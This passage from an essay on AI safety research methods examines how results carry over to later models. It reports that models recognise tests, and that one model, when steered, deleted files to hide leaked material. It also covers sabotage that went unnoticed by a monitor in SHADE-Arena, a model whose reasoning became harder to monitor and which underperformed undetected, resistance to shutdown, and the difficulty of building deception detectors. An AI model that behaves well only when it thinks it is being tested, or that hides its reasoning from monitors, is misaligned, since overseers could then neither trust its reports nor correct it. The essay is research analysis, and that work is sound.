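Google DeepMind thinks two things justify the slower approach in this case. The team can examine new frontier models before almost anyone else, along with private data such as transcripts from reinforcement learning, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting. It also has unusually good judgement about which observations to investigate further. Google DeepMind doesn't expect many other researchers to meet these conditions.

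Judgement seems the stronger of the two reasons. Access to a rich setting makes a long exploration less likely to fail, but a team with that access could also drop one question after two weeks and start on another that is just as promising. A researcher who can recognise a good idea before there is outside evidence for it has a reason to continue. However, people are poor judges of whether they have this ability, and Google DeepMind's account doesn't include how many of the Anthropic team's explorations failed.

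Critics object that short time limits may prevent breakthroughs, because the most important discoveries often come from open-ended work whose value nobody could have predicted. One commenter on the December post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to produce results within ten years.

Google DeepMind's team says this might be true, though its members disagree about how much weight to give it. They agree that some researchers should do undirected work, but think the field already has plenty of it. Their main reply is that a time-box is only a point to check in. Researchers who still have ideas or see signs of progress can carry on, as long as they do so deliberately. They can also stay on a hard problem by spending two weeks on one approach, then two weeks on another.

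This reply is more lenient than the rule of one extension, which applies to anyone who hasn't found a proxy task, even if they still have ideas. The two are compatible if the rule limits how long researchers spend on one approach rather than on the whole problem.

The disagreement then depends on how early a good approach shows promise. In the example above, productive directions usually showed some sign within two weeks. If only 20% of them did, two weeks without a sign would lower the chance that a direction was productive from 30% to just 26%. Someone who stopped then would give up everything they had learned for a new direction that was barely more promising. The team accepts that results take longer in some areas, such as the design of new model architectures, and that the time-box should be longer there. In other areas, it thinks researchers give up too soon less often than they persist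 too long, as it did with sparse autoencoders.

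## Checking whether a result transfers to later systems

A team that passes its proxy task has learned something about a current model, but it still has to find out whether the result holds for later ones. This is harder with AI than with most technologies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He wished AI safety research were more like car safety research, where a company crashes a few test cars and gets a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real accident.

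### Four ways a good result can mislead

If developers catch a model giving deceptive answers, change its training, and then find fewer deceptive answers, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while he ran a sophisticated doping operation. A training method that appears to remove deception from today's models might lead a later model to hide it.

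The King Lear problem is that an AI might behave well as long as people can shut it down, and differently when they can't. In the play, Lear divides his kingdom according to what his daughters tell him while he is still king, and the two who flatter him turn on him once they have power. In the Volkswagen scandal, engines switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Inspectors can detect this by testing cars on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to seize power.

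Karnofsky's third difficulty is that the systems researchers want to study don't exist yet, so the researchers are like doctors who can experiment only on mice. A method that stops a weak model from deceiving people may work only because the model was bad at deception. He calls the last difficulty the first contact problem. AIs far more capable than people might cooperate with each other so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless, or they might reason with concepts that people could never learn. Methods that worked on human-level systems could then stop working without anyone noticing.

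Current models cheat on tasks and recognise tests, so they resemble future systems more than models did when Karnofsky compared AI safety research to studying human medicine in lab mice. But this makes what he called the Lance Armstrong problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is behaving well or hiding bad behaviour, more pressing. A model capable enough to be worth studying may also realise that it is being studied. Karnofsky expected this, and thought AI safety would come to resemble the social sciences, whose subjects often know that a researcher is watching.

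### What happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran into the problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group of tests places the model in a fictional company where it could, for example, blackmail an executive who plans to replace it. Earlier Claude models quite often did such things. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice in about 52,000 prompts. It was also much more likely than earlier models to say that it might be in a test.

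According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic next compared the finished model with a snapshot from earlier in its training. On the misalignment tests, several sparse autoencoder components had become much more active, including one for fake or suspicious content and one for writing about AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably recognise tests from early on, and that further training had made it pay more attention to the fact that it was being tested.

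To see how much this mattered, the researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten came from sparse autoencoders and four from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one. They then steered the model away from each vector in turn.

| Test set | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
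|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one of the invented temptations, the model had been sharing techniques from the company it worked for with students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. With one of the vectors suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Unusually, its reply contained no reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

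Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might make it misbehave, so the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen sparse autoencoder components. These reduced talk of tests less than the original vectors did and produced no misaligned actions. This control is useful, but it suits the vectors made from pairs of prompts less well, because Anthropic matched the random vectors in size to the other sparse autoencoder vectors and did not standardise the size of the prompt-pair vectors.

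It also doesn't settle whether the vectors carried more than the concept of being tested. Suppose a vector *v* is really the sum of two directions, *e* for being tested and *g* for behaving ethically. Steering against it changes the activations *h* to

*h* − α*v* = *h* − α*e* − α*g*,

so the model loses some of its ethics along with its suspicion. A random vector would contain very little of *g*, so it could pass the control while *v* was still causing the misbehaviour directly. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but it says it can't rule it out.

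The financial crimes test provides some evidence against this explanation. Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned being tested there, so there was presumably less awareness to suppress, and steering produced no misconduct. If the vectors had mainly been removing ethics, they should have caused some misconduct there too. But a model might need stronger steering to commit fraud than to delete some files.

The 8–9% is also the highest result from 14 vectors on one of three test sets. Even for a single vector, 8 cases in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The figure shows that Sonnet's clean record depended partly on recognising tests, but it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet misbehaves in ordinary use.

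In Google DeepMind's retelling, Sonnet deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test, which makes the case sound more sinister than it does in Anthropic's account. Anthropic found no evidence that the model wanted to fool its evaluators, and suspects that noticing a test merely reminds the model of its principles. Under steering, the model most often failed by going along with harmful instructions, not by pursuing its own aims.

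Anthropic also thinks that test awareness explains only part of the improvement over earlier models. Even the most effective vector left Sonnet 4.5 slightly better behaved than Sonnet 4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, noting that the model had also improved on tests that gave it too little context to tell them from real use.

### The same problem in later models

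Anthropic has since tried the same method on several later models. In February 2026, it reported that suppressing test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and had limited effects otherwise (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic suggested two explanations. The model might be less careful when it believes a request is real, which would mean the ordinary tests were too optimistic. Or it might spot misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, and it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check how often the model raises the possibility of a test when real users attempt misuse.

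Claude Mythos Preview followed a similar pattern. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on its system card, measurements of the model's internals suggested that it recognised about 29% of the audit scenarios as tests. Steering the model to suppress this recognition made it more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on deception. Even with the steering, it behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without it.

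Suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, than in recent earlier models. Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment chapter for Opus 4.7, and the review listed this finding among the concerns that had received the most attention inside the company. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces part of the review.

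Later models still show awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 talked about tests more than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did, although one automated measure showed the opposite. In June 2026 Anthropic described significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5, some of it unspoken. At the end of that month, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did.

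So Sonnet 4.5 was a good stand-in for its successors in at least one respect, because they shared its problem. The method has held up less clearly. According to Mowshowitz, steering reduced Opus 4.6's remarks about tests but had much less effect on its unexpressed awareness of them. A team that counted only the remarks would have overestimated how well the method worked.

### The lie detector that passes its benchmark

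Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Two examples are counting remarks instead of measuring awareness and using a lie detector that picks up only open admissions.

In an invented example, 95% of the deceptive transcripts in a benchmark contain an admission of deception. Detector A catches 99% of these and none of the rest, while detector B catches 80% of both kinds. A scores 94% on the benchmark and B scores 80%, so the team keeps A. If a later model admits its deception in only 10% of cases, A will catch about 10% of them and B will still catch 80%. The more detectors the team tries, the more likely it is to find one that relies on admissions and scores higher than any detector that doesn't.

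Training can make this worse. If developers penalise a model whenever the detector fires, the model can avoid the penalty either by not deceiving anyone or by deceiving people without writing the admissions. The detector stops firing in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell them apart (the Lance Armstrong problem).

A team could protect itself by scoring detectors separately on cases where a model deceives without admitting it. This requires examples the team can trust, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough of them.

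Three researchers at Google DeepMind focus on *strategic deception*, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They compare it with a poker player's bluff. A stick insect and an opossum playing dead also mislead other animals, but not because of what those animals will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with what the victim is likely to believe, as a poker player's would.

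Role-play makes dishonesty harder to measure. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK counts this as dishonest, though the model may have believed it was writing a story for a reader who knew it was fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would be likely to write such prompts, it very often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

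Sometimes a prompt changes what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, it was not lying when it repeated it.

In another case, they asked Gemma, one of Google's open models, a question about viruses. They told it in the prompt that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and instructed it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to frustrate the user's plan, an admission few real deceivers would make.

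Bad labels can make a worse detector outscore a better one. If 70 of 100 transcripts labelled as deceptive are really role-play, a perfect detector of strategic deception would score 30%, and one that responded only to role-play would score 70%.

One remedy is to label a transcript as deceptive only when the model states its intention to deceive in its chain of thought. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models, whose most sophisticated known deception still depends on written reasoning. But this rule labels deception as honest whenever the chain of thought doesn't mention the intention, so detector A would look almost perfect. A detector developed on simple cases might still work on strategic ones, but confirming that requires strategic examples to test it on.

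### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

Because researchers can't test a method on models that don't exist yet, they can instead change one part of the experiment at a time and check whether the result still holds. It makes sense to start with the change that takes the least work, because if the result fails there, they can skip the others.

The easiest check is to test the same model on new data. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, the effect of steering fell from 8–9% on the first set of prompts to a few percent on the second and nothing on the third. Small samples make such drops hard to interpret. If the true rate on the second set had still been 8%, a sample of 50 prompts would have shown one case or none about one time in twelve. The third result is ambiguous for a different reason, because a method for suppressing awareness can have little effect where there is little awareness.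 Researchers need to check that the new data contains the problem before they conclude that a method failed to transfer.

The next step is to test the result on a model from another family. For example, the clearer instructions that ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown seemed to work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini too, but not always on the company's Codex models. Confusion may explain Gemini's resistance, but it evidently doesn't fully explain the behaviour of models that specialise in coding. The test may also need changing. Smith and colleagues warn that results from an evaluation designed for one model can mean something different in another. Anyone who counted Gemma's wrong answers as lies without reading the explanations, for instance, would misinterpret the result.

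A result can change gradually as models get larger. For example, Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids recovered 59.8% of the gap for the largest model trained by reinforcement learning alone, compared with an average of about 76% for such models. The two numbers cover different problems, so they don't prove that the method weakens with size, but they are a reason to test it on even larger models.

The test may also stop working before the method does. The MASK scenarios were generally less convincing to larger and newer models, so a team that tested its detector on a series of increasingly large models would gradually stop measuring what it intended to measure. And a method can pass this check without being useful. Researchers showed early on that sparse autoencoders still worked when scaled up to frontier models, but this was little evidence of what the tool was good for.

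Researchers come closest to a real test of transfer when they write down a prediction before the next generation of models arrives, then check it on those models. They should also write down which result would prove them wrong, since almost any outcome can look like partial success afterwards. For example, after Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, someone might reasonably have predicted that suppressing test awareness would affect misuse but hardly affect deception. If the review of Opus 4.7 is accurate, that prediction would have failed on the next model.

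Anthropic's system card gives another example, a test called SHADE-Arena in which researchers tell a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task while an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, watches for suspicious behaviour. When the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 completed both tasks unnoticed in 31% of attempts, the highest rate until then. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43%. A developer who had judged the monitor by its performance against Opus 4.1 would have overestimated how well it would work one generation later. Anthropic attributes the change mainly to better use of tools, not to greater skill at sabotage. But when the monitor could read the reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 1.5% of attempts.

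The last step is an independent red team, outsiders who try to show that the result is wrong. This is expensive, and one clean report proves less than people might expect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is hiding something. Suppose also that an audit catches such a model 58% of the time, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still about 15%. A second clean audit lowers it to 7% if the two teams' mistakes are independent, but leaves it at 15% if they share every blind spot.

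It therefore matters who the auditors are. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the AI evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to Mythos Preview's review of its own successor. The UK institute's work on Sonnet 4.5 better shows what outsiders can add, because it helped Anthropic distinguish a model's ability to recognise tests from its habit of thinking about them.

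### When a setting expires

A result can pass several of these checks and still become useless when models change. A standard test Anthropic used to check whether a model's written reasoning was faithful depended on the model misbehaving in subtle ways. By the time of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's recent models no longer did this regularly, so the test's results had become uninformative. Anthropic said it had no workable replacement.

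The tests of blackmail and similar crimes had a related problem. Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's explanation. The suite consisted of many variations on three stories, and the model often remarked that all three looked like tests. Anthropic assumed that the model also recognised them as tests when it didn't say so.

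A method that has stopped working may be worth trying again on later models. Sonnet 4.5 resisted most prefill attacks, and even when one succeeded, it usually went back to refusing after a few words. But Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to these attacks than Sonnet 4.6.

The most consequential case so far concerns the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader is less likely to notice misbehaviour in it. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught by the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"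 has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a statement in the model's system card that the decline held across most output lengths.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to hide. It found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

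The flags and the loss of monitorability are hard to separate. The number of flags depends on how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices:

flags = rate of misbehaviour × chance of detection.

If the chance of detection had halved, the number of flags would have halved even if behaviour had not improved. OpenAI's other tests also found that Astra was better at staying within its authorised limits, so a lower chance of detection is less likely to explain the whole drop. Still, this is much the same ambiguity that Karnofsky described, but in a model that people now use.

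Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored a 2025 paper warning that this kind of monitoring was valuable but fragile, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

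Some results that used a chain of thought don't depend on the reasoning being readable. The shutdown study's main evidence was a count of how often Gemini complied, which would mean the same if nobody could read the model's reasoning, although researchers would lose the quick way of finding a hypothesis to test. Findings that rest on the *absence* of something in the chain of thought, such as a report that a model never considered cheating, are much less likely to transfer. Researchers who publish them should state which model they used and how readable its reasoning was, so that others can tell when the finding no longer applies.

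### If dangerous systems are not language models

All of these checks use language models or closely related models. Someone who expects the first dangerous systems to work on quite different principles could accept every result and still doubt that any of the results matter.

Google DeepMind's team expects later systems to differ only modestly from today's if AGI comes soon. It argues that trying hard to understand the most advanced current systems is a fairly robust strategy even if the technology changes, since researchers will move on to the new systems when they appear. The team accepts that people who expect a sharp break might reasonably prefer more basic science. They could study questions that have stayed relevant across many designs, such as *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. But the team doubts that such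 work would make transfer much easier to predict.

The first answer defends the researchers' habits better than it defends their findings. A team that has learned to distrust its proxy tasks will be better prepared for a new kind of AI, even if its steering vectors are useless there. Some methods should also transfer to a wider range of systems than others. Varying the instructions and counting the outcomes requires only a system that accepts instructions. Steering requires access to the system's internals and a way to find concepts in them, and reading the chain of thought requires the system to produce one that people can understand.

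The strategy also depends on having time to adapt. Karnofsky thought his lab mice problem was temporary, because researchers would eventually have the systems they needed to study. But he worried that by then companies might be copying those systems as fast as they could and using them for all kinds of work, including research to make AI more capable.

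## What economics and biology show about searching where data is easy to get

Nobody can yet check whether alignment researchers have chosen good settings, but biologists can look back over decades of research and examine what they missed by studying what was convenient. Economists have also given people a small search problem and observed how they searched. In both cases, many people search at once and can see what the others find, so the problem is quite different from one person looking for keys under a streetlight.

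### How a good find can leave a group worse off

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024; revised June 2025), an economics working paper, is the most direct study of searching where data is easy to get. In its model, a group of people choose among several projects, each with a low, medium or high payoff. They know how common each payoff is but not which projects have it. They choose in turn, and after the first period everyone learns the payoffs of the chosen projects and chooses again. People who pick the same project each receive its full payoff.

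One of the paper's examples has five people and five projects. A project pays 0 with a probability of 70%, 6 with a probability of 10%, and 15 with a probability of 20%, so an unknown project is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 on average. If nobody knows anything, people lose nothing by spreading out, so they try all five. The chance that at least one project pays 15 is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%,

and if one does, everyone can take it in the second period. Each person can expect about 14.6 in total.

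Now suppose that everyone learns at the start that a certain project pays 6. Anyone who tries an unknown project gives up 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 for a 20% chance of earning 9 more in the second period, which is worth only 1.8. So everyone chooses the known project twice and earns 12, and nobody looks for the project that pays 15. If they had learned instead that one project pays nothing, they would have tried the other four and earned about 13.5 each.

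The explorer alone gives up 2.4, while each of the five people gains 1.8, for a total benefit of 5 × 1.8 = 9. Each person would therefore prefer someone else to explore, which economists call free-riding. This happens even though nobody has misjudged the odds.

This happens only when the known project has a middling payoff, between about 5.5 and 7.5 with the other numbers fixed. If it pays less, people explore anyway, and if it pays more, the group does at least as well as it would have done knowing nothing.

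### Mountains and gems

In December 2024 the researchers tested the model in a preregistered online experiment with 180 participants, mostly students. In each round, a group of five players chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively. In some rounds, the researchers showed everyone what one mountain contained before the first choice. The table covers the 480 rounds in which any number of players could share a mountain without reducing its payoff.

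| What players saw at the start | Hidden mountains explored | Found a diamond, if there was one | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and rounds, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that seeing a ruby cut a group's earnings by about 5% and its chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. The loss of earnings was small partly because a ruby was worth more than half as much as a diamond. Groups that saw a ruby also earned more than uninformed groups in the first period, but trailed them by a larger amount in the second.

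The model predicts that nobody will explore after seeing a ruby, but players still explored 45% of the hidden mountains. Less risk-averse players were more likely to turn the ruby down.

The researchers then added competition in two smaller sets of 120 rounds each. When only the first three players to choose a mountain received its payoff, seeing a ruby no longer lowered earnings. It still reduced exploration by about 20 points and the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 points, though the evidence for the second effect is weak. When only the first player received the payoff, seeing a ruby affected neither exploration nor the chance of finding a diamond.

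Competition helps because it makes the ruby worthless to latecomers. If three players can share it, the other two have to try something else, but the first three still have no reason to leave. If only one can have it, five players spread out over five mountains regardless of what they have seen. Scientists' situation seems closer to the first version, where players lose little by sharing. The researchers cite an estimate that projects that come second to a finding still get about 79% as many citations as those that come first. They also note that fierce competition can lead scientists to rush and do worse work.

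### Early leads in the search for disease genes

People with Tangier disease have extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between the disease and a gene called APOA1, and much of the research then focused on that gene. Scientists did not identify the real cause, mutations in another gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, had received a similar number of publications, but early work found only weak links. Researchers searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991.

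To test whether this pattern is general, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. Their sample covers 5,519 diseases from 1980 to 2019. They classed links in the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs, the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. For each disease, they then identified the best link found before 2000 and looked at what happened afterwards.

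According to the paper's abstract, diseases with promising early targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. The paper also reports a 2.8-year delay in reaching a breakthrough. Both figures match its results for diseases with more than 25 publications. In the main analysis, with a cut-off of about ten publications, the gap is 10.5 points and the delay is 1.7 years. With a cut-off of five, the gap shrinks to about 4 points and could be due to chance.

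The best evidence for the mechanism is that after a medium find, the number of new genes researchers tried per paper fell by about 24% relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. But for some diseases with a medium find, there may have been nothing better to discover. In an analysis of only the diseases that did have a breakthrough by 2019, the estimated delay fell to about nine months and was no longer statistically significant.

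They also tried to separate cause from coincidence with an *instrumental variable*, something that influences which genes scientists study first but should affect the outcome only through that choice. Human genes that have a counterpart in laboratory mice are cheaper to study, and they appear in the literature about 2.6 years earlier than other genes. If many of the mouse-shared genes for a disease are of medium value, scientists are more likely to come across a medium-value gene early because it was convenient to study. For Tangier disease, 7 of 27 mouse-shared genes were of medium value, compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

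This method gives much larger estimates, a 60-point drop in the chance of a breakthrough and a delay of about 16 years. These estimates aren't comparable with the earlier figures, because the comparison group now includes diseases whose breakthrough had happened by 2000.

The instrument is also open to doubt. The shares of low, medium and high-value genes add up to 100%, so a disease with more medium-value genes has less room for high-value ones, and the instrument may partly measure whether there was a breakthrough to find. The DisGeNET score also rises with mouse experiments and the number of publications, so a gene can score higher because it is convenient to study. But genes with higher scores also lead to more patents and approved drugs, so the score doesn't only measure popularity. The genetics results make the streetlight effect plausible in real science, but its size is very uncertain.

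The evidence on competition is weaker here than in the laboratory. Among the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists, a medium find lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points. Among the quarter with the most, the estimated reduction was 4 points, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been a reduction twice as large as in the first group, or an increase. The estimated delays were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

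### Why the same genes keep getting the attention

Medium finds are only one reason for scientists to stay with familiar genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to predict the number of papers on each human gene. They began with 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as a gene's length and how much of its product cells make. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

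| Information used for the prediction | Rank correlation with number of papers |
|---|---|
| The 15 most informative features | 0.61 |
| All 430 features | 0.64 |
| All features, and the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| All features, and the number of papers on the same gene in other species | 0.87 |

Scientists had already suspected that the 15 features affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. But some of the features, such as how badly a mutation harms the organism, also reflect a gene's importance. The 0.87 is also hard to interpret, because interest in a human gene can lead people to study it in mice, and vice versa.

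Research funding gives a better comparison. Spending by the US National Institutes of Health was more closely related to how easy a gene had been to study than to what researchers knew about its role in disease. Predictions based on the genes' features and the history of research in other species had a correlation of 0.70 with spending, compared with 0.43 for predictions based on known links between genes and diseases. Combining the two sets of information raised the correlation only to 0.73.

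Scientists give some weight to importance when choosing which genes to study. The most studied genes were three to five times more likely to show genetic signs of being important, but they received about 13 times as much attention as the least studied. The 16% of genes that were already in the literature by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues also found that large experiments had already produced useful starting data for 83% of the genes that had never been the subject of a full paper, so many of these genes were neglected even though they were no longer hard to study.

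Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the stage of research at which neglected genes get dropped. Modern experiments can test nearly every gene at once, so they should make it easier to look beyond the familiar ones. In 148 studies of gene activity, scientists found changes in 18,295 genes, which were about as well studied as human genes in general. The titles and abstracts named only 161 of these genes, and those were far better known than the rest. Later papers that cited the studies also concentrated on well-known genes.

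An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, so which genes it names is more revealing than how few it names. The researchers can't tell exactly when scientists drop the other genes between the experiment and the write-up. Scientists may be making sensible decisions about which results to trust, although the same pattern appeared in four kinds of experiment.

Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to justify choosing popular genes. Since 2001, papers on less studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. For large-scale experiments, Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a gene's popularity and citations, so researchers who run them have little to gain or lose by naming an obscure gene. This may not reassure junior scientists, because citation counts leave out projects that never produced a paper.

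The habit carried over even to a new disease. Early in the pandemic, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that scientists were overlooking genes that large experiments had linked to the disease, unless those genes were already well studied.

These findings complicate Hoelzemann and colleagues' advice that funders pay for "floodlights" that illuminate a whole field, such as the Human Genome Project. Stoeger and colleagues concluded that, with rare exceptions, the genome project had not been enough to make scientists explore new genes. Better data helps only if people follow it up. Richardson and colleagues built a tool that shows scientists how well studied each of their candidate genes is. With an early version, they picked out a gene that nobody had investigated in ageing. It led them to discover that long genes become less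 active as animals age, and two other groups reported the same finding within months.

### The same mice, opposite verdicts

Laboratory mice are convenient to study, but a finding in mice has to carry over to people to be useful for medicine. In 2013, Seok and colleagues compared how about 5,000 genes respond to burns, injury and bacterial toxins in the two species. They found almost no correlation, according to *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*. In 2015, Takao and Miyakawa analysed the same data and found a strong correlation. *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* quotes the 2013 conclusion that mouse models "poorly" mimic human inflammatory disease and the 2015 conclusion that they "greatly" mimic it.

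According to *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs*, Seok and colleagues compared genes that changed in people, regardless of whether they also changed in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa compared only genes that changed significantly in both species.

Suppose, for example, that 100 genes change by the same amount in injured people, half upwards and half downwards. In mice, 20 of these genes (ten up and ten down) change exactly as they do in people, and the other 80 don't respond. The correlation between the species is 0.45 across all 100 genes, but 1 across the 20 that changed in both.

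Both calculations are correct. The first tests whether mice reproduce the human response, and the second tests whether the shared part of the response goes in the same direction. But a scientist who has only a mouse result needs to know how often a gene that changes in mice also changes in people. Neither selection gives this rate directly, because both require the human data first. If another 30 genes changed only in mice, the rate in the example would be 20 out of 50, or 40%.

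Clinical trials provide a separate test. *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models* reports that treatments developed in animals had failed to suppress inflammation in severely injured patients in more than 150 trials. These failures suggest that agreement on a selected set of genes is a poor guide to whether a treatment will work, but they don't prove that Seok and colleagues were right about the genes, because treatments fail for many reasons. The dispute has continued, and *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model* later found that many of the genes that respond to a bacterial toxin in mouse cells also play a part in human sepsis.

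### Choosing experiments at random

Scientists can also mislead themselves by collecting data that is easy to explain. *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, simulates groups of scientists who choose experiments, build theories from the results and share what they learn. The simulated world has 20 or 100 measurable properties, and observations of it fall into clusters. Each scientist fixes the value of one property, records others, and fits a small neural network to summarise the data. This network serves as the scientist's theory.

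The researchers compared random experiments with several deliberate strategies. A confirmation-seeker experiments near earlier results that its theory explains well, and a falsifier experiments near those it explains badly. Two other strategies are to experiment where two scientists' theories disagree and to experiment as far as possible from anything seen before. The table shows the difference in average error between each strategy's theories and those from random choice, across 9,060 simulations and in arbitrary units. A positive number means a larger error than random choice.

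| Strategy | Error on the scientists' own data | Error on the whole simulated world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Confirmation-seekers therefore seemed to have the best theories when they actually had the worst. Scientists who let their theories guide them kept collecting less varied data, which was easier to summarise. Novelty-seekers, however, collected varied but unrepresentative data. The ranking didn't change when the scientists started with up to 100 random observations, which gave them better theories to work from.

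Random choice did well partly because Dubova and colleagues tested the theories on a representative sample of the whole world, and random experiments provide something close to that. The researchers didn't account for scientists who specialise, or for theory-led experiments being easier or faster to do. A geneticist looking for the cause of one disease doesn't need to understand all 19,000 protein-coding genes equally well, and choosing which genes to study at random would waste most of the effort.

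Real scientists also can't choose entirely at random. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a blog post about the work, describes a hypothetical researcher who studies how people read charts and picks the chart types, the task and the data at random. Someone still has to decide which charts and tasks to choose from. The simulations better support choosing some experiments at random as a check than choosing all of them that way.

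### When convenient data does harm

Players in the gem experiment and simulated scientists who stayed with convenient data saw good results, so they had little reason to look elsewhere. Groups with a ruby were ahead after the first period, and simulated scientists who sought confirmation had the smallest errors on their own data. Seeing a topaz was much less risky, because players who saw one kept exploring.

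Convenient data is therefore most harmful when people find it good enough to keep working with and judge their progress only by more data of the same kind. To notice the problem, they need evidence chosen differently, such as a representative sample in the simulations or a trial in patients for the mouse studies.

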